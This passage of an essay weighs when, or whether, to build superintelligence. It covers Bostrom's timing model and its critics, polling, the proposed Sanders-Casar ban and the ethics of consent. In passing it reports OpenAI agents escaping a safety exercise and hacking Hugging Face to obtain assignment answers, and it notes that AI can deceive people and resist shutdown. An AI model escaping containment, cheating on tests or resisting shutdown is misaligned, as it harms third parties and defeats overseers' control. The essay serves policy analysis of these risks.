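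Hubinger's 10% figure covers everything that might happen in ten years, including the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, whereas Bostrom's figure is the chance of extinction if someone launches one today. If there were only an even chance of a launch within the decade, and all the danger came from it, a 10% risk over the decade would mean a 20% risk per launch. Hubinger's estimate presumably also allows for future safety research, in which case the risk of launching now would be higher still. The model's results for a 10% risk, which are to launch now if safety improves by 10% a year and to wait about a year and a half if it improves by 50% a year, therefore don't follow from Hubinger's estimate.

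METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review in October 2026 of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This is modestly reassuring about those models, but it is no reason to expect a low risk from a superintelligence, which would by definition be far more capable. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

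Nobody has measured the speed of safety progress either. In an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He thought the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work but said nobody had a strong argument that they would. Because these inputs are so uncertain, people who disagree about the danger can each find a cell in Bostrom's tables that supports what they already wanted to do.

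### What an average can hide

Bostrom notes that the chance of doom could more generally represent the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the simple model would then favor killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. This would give an average of 42 years per person, compared with 40 if everyone were left alone.

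Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the effect on life expectancy, and that his later models include more factors. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the statistics are the same, and that people who care about equality would object to such unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to reject the massacre, and also reasons not to judge a policy by average life expectancy, whatever risk it allows.

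The commenter went further and argued that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think Bostrom's gamble worse than the massacre. The massacre would leave about 240 million people, who could have descendants, while a failed launch would leave nobody.

Death is also the worst outcome in the model. Several commenters feared that a few powerful people might control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A summary on the same forum, *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists the handling of outcomes worse than extinction as one of the paper's two biggest weaknesses, and suggests that voters could easily imagine their political enemies winning forever. If a launch were as likely to give people 1,400 years of misery as 1,400 good years, the expected benefit would disappear.

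### What living people care about

The other weakness in that summary is that it leaves out people's concern for humanity's survival, apart from their own lives and those of their families. Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the main discussion. Existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A calculation for their benefit is incomplete without these wishes.

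Bostrom answered the parts separately. He thought that love for children, a reason to wait, and love for ageing parents, a reason to hurry, may roughly cancel out. He added that AI could explain the world to people, most of whom don't understand their own devices now. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needed its own analysis, which he had left for future work. This is a large concession, because that wish is the one most directly at stake.

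Another commenter, habryka, asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. If an alchemist in 1400 had made a potion with a 10% chance of making everyone live for 1,400 years and a 90% chance of killing them all, then by the same arithmetic people with 30 years left would have gained by drinking it. Humanity would then probably have died out six centuries ago.

Bostrom replied that governments do little for people who might live thousands of years from now, and that his earlier papers, which counted all future people equally, were even further from how societies make decisions. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately, but he doesn't claim that it is correct. A defender of the paper added that birth rates are falling, and cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked a simple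 question about extinction did not find it uniquely bad.

That is decent evidence that most people aren't longtermists. But a person can have few children and save little for the future while still being horrified at the thought of humanity ending. Habryka gave the example of a world in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily. He thought nearly all politicians would call that a catastrophe, though by the model's terms nothing would be lost.

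The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is harsher, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. He suspects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would refuse even 1% and wonder what the questioner had been smoking. He regards overriding such preferences for people's own good as a kind of paternalism, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. (Whose consent a launch would need is a separate question.)

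Häggström has no survey to support his guess about the answers, but his complaint about how Bostrom presents the argument is stronger. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then say he was only working out what one view implies. Bostrom does warn that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own. But he also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and ends with a slogan about moving quickly. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

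Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the paper that month in the newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", but added below it that pausing might make sense at the very end.

### Other medicine and the assumed 1,400 years

Much of the case for haste depends on people having no other way to live longer. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could postpone the best launch date considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he says, they might favour waiting 50 years, since most of them would still be alive. He also models a case in which the death rate falls to its post-launch level before any launch. In that case, with a discount rate of 1.5%, a starting risk of 50% and the machine ready, the best wait is 14.9 years.

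A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, though he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that technical progress was slow, and hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Other commenters proposed cryonics, which preserves the dead at very low temperatures in case future medicine can revive them. Bostrom thought there was a fair chance that current methods preserve enough for revival, but saw formidable social obstacles, since almost nobody signs up.

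The critic is right that advances in ordinary medicine matter. If they doubled the average person's remaining life to 80 years, the best wait at a starting risk of 20% would be 6.6 years instead of 8 months. They wouldn't have to cure ageing to do this, but they would have to reach most of the world.

Another commenter suspected that Bostrom had picked 1,400 years to get interesting results, and that a million years would have favoured an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but said that even a billion years wouldn't have this effect in his fuller models. It wouldn't in the basic timing model either. With safety improving by 10% a year, an unlimited lifespan would shorten the 8-month wait to 5 months and the 9.4-year wait to 9.1 years. The waits would change far more if superintelligence proved disappointing and people lived only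 60 more years after its launch. They should then wait almost 11 years at a starting risk of 20% and over 19 years at 50%. The assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing soon after its launch therefore matters much more than how many centuries people would then live.

### If future people count a little

The exact waiting times matter less than they seem to, because people lose very little by waiting somewhat too long. At a starting risk of 20%, launching immediately gives them 1,120 expected years, and waiting the ideal 8 months adds less than one year.

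A commenter used this to test how much a small sacrifice would achieve. If people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they would still expect about 1,008 years, but they could wait 11 years instead of 8 months. The chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In every case in Bostrom's main table, the same sacrifice allowed at least four more years of waiting. If people gave up half of their life expectancy, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case. (The commenter also reproduced Bostrom's table and found a misprint in it, which suggests that the calculation is reliable.)

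Future people can also go directly into the sum. Bostrom's formula, with safety improving by 10% a year and no discounting, gives the following waits:

| Who counts | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people alive now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also future people, who together count as much as people alive now | 7 years | 17 years |
| Only humanity's long-term survival | 29 years | 38 years |

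In the middle row, all future generations combined have the same weight as 1,400 years for each person alive today. This is tiny by longtermist standards, but it makes the shorter wait ten times as long. The last row uses an assumed total risk of 0.1% a year from dangers other than AI.

The waits differ so much because a living person faces a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while humanity as a whole faces a much smaller one. Binder (2021) had reached a similar conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. He drew the worrying inference that an advance in safety research could increase the danger to humanity. Suppose a selfish developer has 40 years left to live and would never launch a machine with a 98%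 chance of killing everyone. If a new safety technique cuts that chance to 90% and no further progress is likely, the developer gains by launching, which puts humanity in far more danger than before.

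## Calls to prohibit superintelligence without public consent

The selfish developer in Binder's example decides for eight billion other people without asking them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

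The first signatories, who had little else in common, included the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. According to Fortune (2025), there were more than 1,000 others.

According to Hardin, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the Statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This description covers only the first condition. Under the second, people could refuse a machine that every expert considered safe, perhaps because they didn't want to live in a world it ran.

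### What people told pollsters

The institute released a poll with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes an online survey of 2,000 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that superhuman AI would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

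When the pollsters asked how such AI should be developed, 30% of respondents said it never should be. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

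The institute adds the first two groups together and reports that 64% don't want superhuman AI until it is safe. That fairly counts the people who oppose building it now, but nearly half of them would oppose it whatever scientists concluded. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", even people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who were content with normal business.

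The poll also tested the cosmic argument, in a small way. Some 56% of respondents thought space exploration and colonisation was a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. At least 22% must have given both answers, so a person can find the cosmic future attractive and still count the danger against building the machine. (Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to build, though some of them may have tripped over the double negative and meant only that extinction would be bad.)

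Opposition was 72% among people who did well on a quiz about AI and 49% among those who did badly. The quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and resist being shut down, so it partly measured how alarming respondents believed AI to be. The gap therefore doesn't clearly show that informed people are more cautious. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development.

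The institute campaigns for a ban, so surveys by other organisations are a useful check. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in the same month and found that people saw both risks and benefits. This is compatible with the institute's result, because the Wisconsin researchers asked about AI in general. A Quinnipiac poll in April 2025 also found the public divided, with 44% expecting AI to do more harm than good and 38% expecting the opposite (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025).

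Small changes in a poll question can change the answers a lot. In March 2025, 37% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Some of the difference may be a real change in opinion, but Politico's figure also includes people who saw only a moderate risk.

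*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives an older example. When another pollster asked Americans whether to slow AI down or speed it up, 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up. When the question was more detailed, 72% still wanted to slow it down, but 15% wanted to speed it up. The AIMS survey also let people answer that the pace was fine. In that survey, 30% chose that answer and only about half said the pace was too fast.

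People also agree with proposals that conflict with each other. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, but even more supported regulating AI like ordinary software.

Pollsters have seldom asked directly whether people would accept machines replacing humanity. The closest item in the Bryson Gillette poll concerned machines replacing human decision-making, which 65% called a good reason not to build them. In the 2023 round of the AIMS survey, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on AI that could feel. This is bad news for Faggella, who thinks that only a conscious machine could deserve to succeed humanity. (De Garis's audiences were far more willing to take the risk, but they had chosen to hear a Cosmist speak.)

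These polls are much better evidence that the public hasn't consented than of what it would choose after studying the question for a month. Confusion about the question doesn't count as consent, just as a surgeon who hasn't managed to explain an operation can't treat the patient's confusion as permission.

### From the Statement to a bill

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed a halt to building data centres until Congress passed a law on the dangers of AI, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would:

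- permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses humans in most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity
- ban any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, such as the capacity to automate AI research
- stop companies from training or modifying any AI that takes at least 10²⁵ operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules in place.

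People who recklessly break some of these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

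The bill is stricter than the Statement because its ban on superintelligence would remain, unless a later Congress repealed it, even if scientists and the public both came to want superintelligence. OpenAI has suggested raising the limits on AI gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. That resembles the Statement's first condition, on safety, but doesn't include the second, on public support.

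The definition of a precursor is the biggest problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that Sanders and Casar said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, the bill would make it a crime to develop or even possess some existing AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to deceive humans as another precursor, and the Bryson Gillette quiz treated that as something AI can already do.

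Casar wants to halt some existing capabilities, so this isn't simply a drafting mistake. But he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. A poll in which 64% of respondents oppose superhuman AI for now is also no evidence that they want to give up the models they use at work.

The bill's coverage of a company's private use of AI is easier to defend. When Sanders announced the bill, he mentioned an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). OpenAI hadn't released anything to the public, but its agents still harmed another company.

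Sanders also objects to the cosmic argument itself. He wrote in *The Atlantic* in October that the richest people in Silicon Valley are ready to let machines take over from humans, according to a Ukrainian summary, Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026). One of his examples is a post from that month in which Elon Musk called humanity the "biological bootloader" and described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a good outcome for it. A bootloader is a small program that starts up a larger one. Musk had told a jury in April that he was pro-human. He could still consider himself pro-human, since a bootloader doesn't have to be deleted once the computer is running, but the comparison understandably worried Sanders.

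The Senate sent the bill to a committee in September, and it had not moved by early December, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress. President Trump could veto it, and he told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with AI that builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might vote for it.

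### Consent and the ethics of imposing risk

The moral case for the Statement's second condition runs roughly as follows:

1. Exposing someone to a serious risk of death normally requires that person's consent, or at least a fair procedure that takes their interests into account.
2. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to such a risk.
3. Most people have not consented, and no fair procedure has approved the risk on their behalf.
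4. A benefit to the cosmos is not a benefit to the people exposed, so it can't replace their consent or compensate them.
5. Developers therefore may not build superintelligence yet.

The scientists would have to settle the second premise. If they agreed that the risk was negligible, the argument would lose most of its force, though people could still object to living under such a machine.

The first premise has to allow for a fair procedure because a rule of unanimous consent would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives to work slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way, and anyone who goes out with a cough might infect a stranger who later dies. If only one person in a million refused to accept a risk, 8,000 people worldwide would still refuse. Unanimity can't help us choose between building superintelligence and banning it, because it would forbid the ban too, since some people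 would rather accept the risk of superintelligence than grow old without it.

In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a more workable rule, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this standard. Pedestrians face some danger from drivers, but they also get ambulances and fresh food, drivers have to obey speed limits, and insurers pay people who get hurt.

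One signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that unless people develop superintelligence under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. Compensation would also be impossible if a company killed everyone, because no one would be left to receive it.

The cosmic argument doesn't make up for the lack of public consent. The owners of a factory that might explode can offer the people living nearby jobs, cheap electricity or money. It would be absurd to offer them the happiness of ten trillion strangers in another galaxy instead. Some residents might care enough about those strangers to accept, which would be generous, but they can't accept on their neighbors' behalf.

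Bostrom's 2026 argument does better by Hansson's standard, because the long lives he hopes for would go to the people who took the risk. If everyone really would share in them, superintelligence could meet that standard at a fairly high level of danger. But expecting to benefit from something isn't the same as agreeing to it. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery works against him here, because surgeons need a competent adult's consent even when the operation would benefit the patient.

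States sometimes expose people to death without their individual consent, as when they conscript soldiers. A defender of the cosmic argument could claim that the stakes justify something similar. But conscription usually requires a law, and voters can remove the politicians who passed it. If the comparison works, it supports taking the proposal to a legislature rather than letting a company decide.

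### The people who would die waiting

The most serious reply to these calls is that a ban also imposes deaths on people without their consent, because, as Bostrom argues, superintelligence might save some of the people who die every day.

A supporter of the ban could say that a launch would kill people, whereas a ban would only let them die. This difference matters, but it doesn't refute the reply. A legislature that forbids a possible cure is more like a drug regulator than a bystander, and regulators who delay a good drug owe patients an explanation.

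Regulators have a fairly good reason for withholding untested drugs, which is that the drugs can kill people too. They sometimes make exceptions for dying patients who want to try such a drug, because the danger falls mainly on the patient. The risk of launching a superintelligence, by contrast, can't be limited to the people willing to take it.

Old and sick people should therefore have a say, but not the only say. On Bostrom's figures they have the most to gain from an early launch, but it isn't obvious that they would vote for one. In the Bryson Gillette poll, opponents of superhuman AI tended to be older than average and supporters younger. Older people may be thinking of their grandchildren, or they may doubt that AI would deliver a cure.

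A ban would also be easier to justify to them if companies could keep developing medical AI. Many supporters of the Statement want to allow this. The bill may allow less of it, because its pause applies to any system above the computing threshold, whatever its purpose.

This reply does count heavily against a permanent ban. Under most of Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today do best by waiting months or decades, not forever. If scientists one day agreed that a superintelligence would be safe and most people wanted it, keeping the ban would let people die of old age for no good reason. The Statement would allow the ban to be lifted in that case, so in this respect it is better than the bill.

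### Future beings and mistaken majorities

An advocate of the cosmic argument may object that a referendum of the living excludes future beings, who make up nearly everyone with a stake in the result. But a being that nobody ever creates has no complaint about missing the vote, and having a reason to create such beings doesn't give anyone the right to endanger people who already exist.

If future beings had a trustee to vote on their behalf, the trustee would, by Bostrom's arithmetic, care far more about safety than speed, so the vote would probably delay the launch. The trustee would also vote against permanent stagnation if a great future really depends on superintelligence.

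Majorities can be wrong, and people who answer a poll quickly are especially likely to be. The Statement's two conditions partly make up for this. Scientists can still object if the public is too optimistic about safety, and the public can refuse if scientists are willing to let a safe machine control the planet.

If people wrongly refuse to allow superintelligence, some will die who might have lived, but the survivors can change their minds. If they wrongly allow it, there may be no survivors to reverse the decision, which is a good reason to require much more than a bare majority before anyone launches it.

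The Statement doesn't define "strong" support or specify which public must give it. The United States has only about 4% of the world's people, so even a unanimous American vote would not amount to humanity's consent. A citizens' assembly that represents humanity, as Landemore proposes, would be fairer, though its members would have to persuade governments to accept their decision. Most referendums would also exclude children, who have the most years of life to lose.

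### If rivals build it anyway

The most influential reply in Washington is that a rival will build superintelligence if Americans don't. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar has said that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He answers that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on how much risk it will tolerate. This is a fair point about voluntary promises, but it leaves open what to do about China.

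The reply can be a good one, depending on the numbers. Suppose a careful developer could launch a machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that this would stop a careless rival from launching one with a 30% chance. If the rival would otherwise be certain to launch, the careful developer should go first, and most people would presumably agree to the lower risk. But if the rival's chance of launching is below one-third, everyone is safer if the careful developer holds back. Racing could also make the careful developer less careful. If it raised the risk from the developer's own machine from 10% to 20%, launching would make sense only if the rival's chance of launching were above two-thirds.

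The developer has to estimate all these probabilities, and has an obvious interest in concluding that its own machine is the safe one and that its rival can't be stopped.

A treaty would reduce the danger from both. The bill would require the new department to seek international agreements, and its sponsors want to use export controls to hold other countries back, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, declined to endorse the ban but had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

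If China ignored an American ban on superintelligence, people everywhere could be exposed to a Chinese system they had no say in. That is a good reason to negotiate quickly, and perhaps to limit how long the United States would wait alone. But Trump said that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, Americans have time to pause and find out whether China will stop too.
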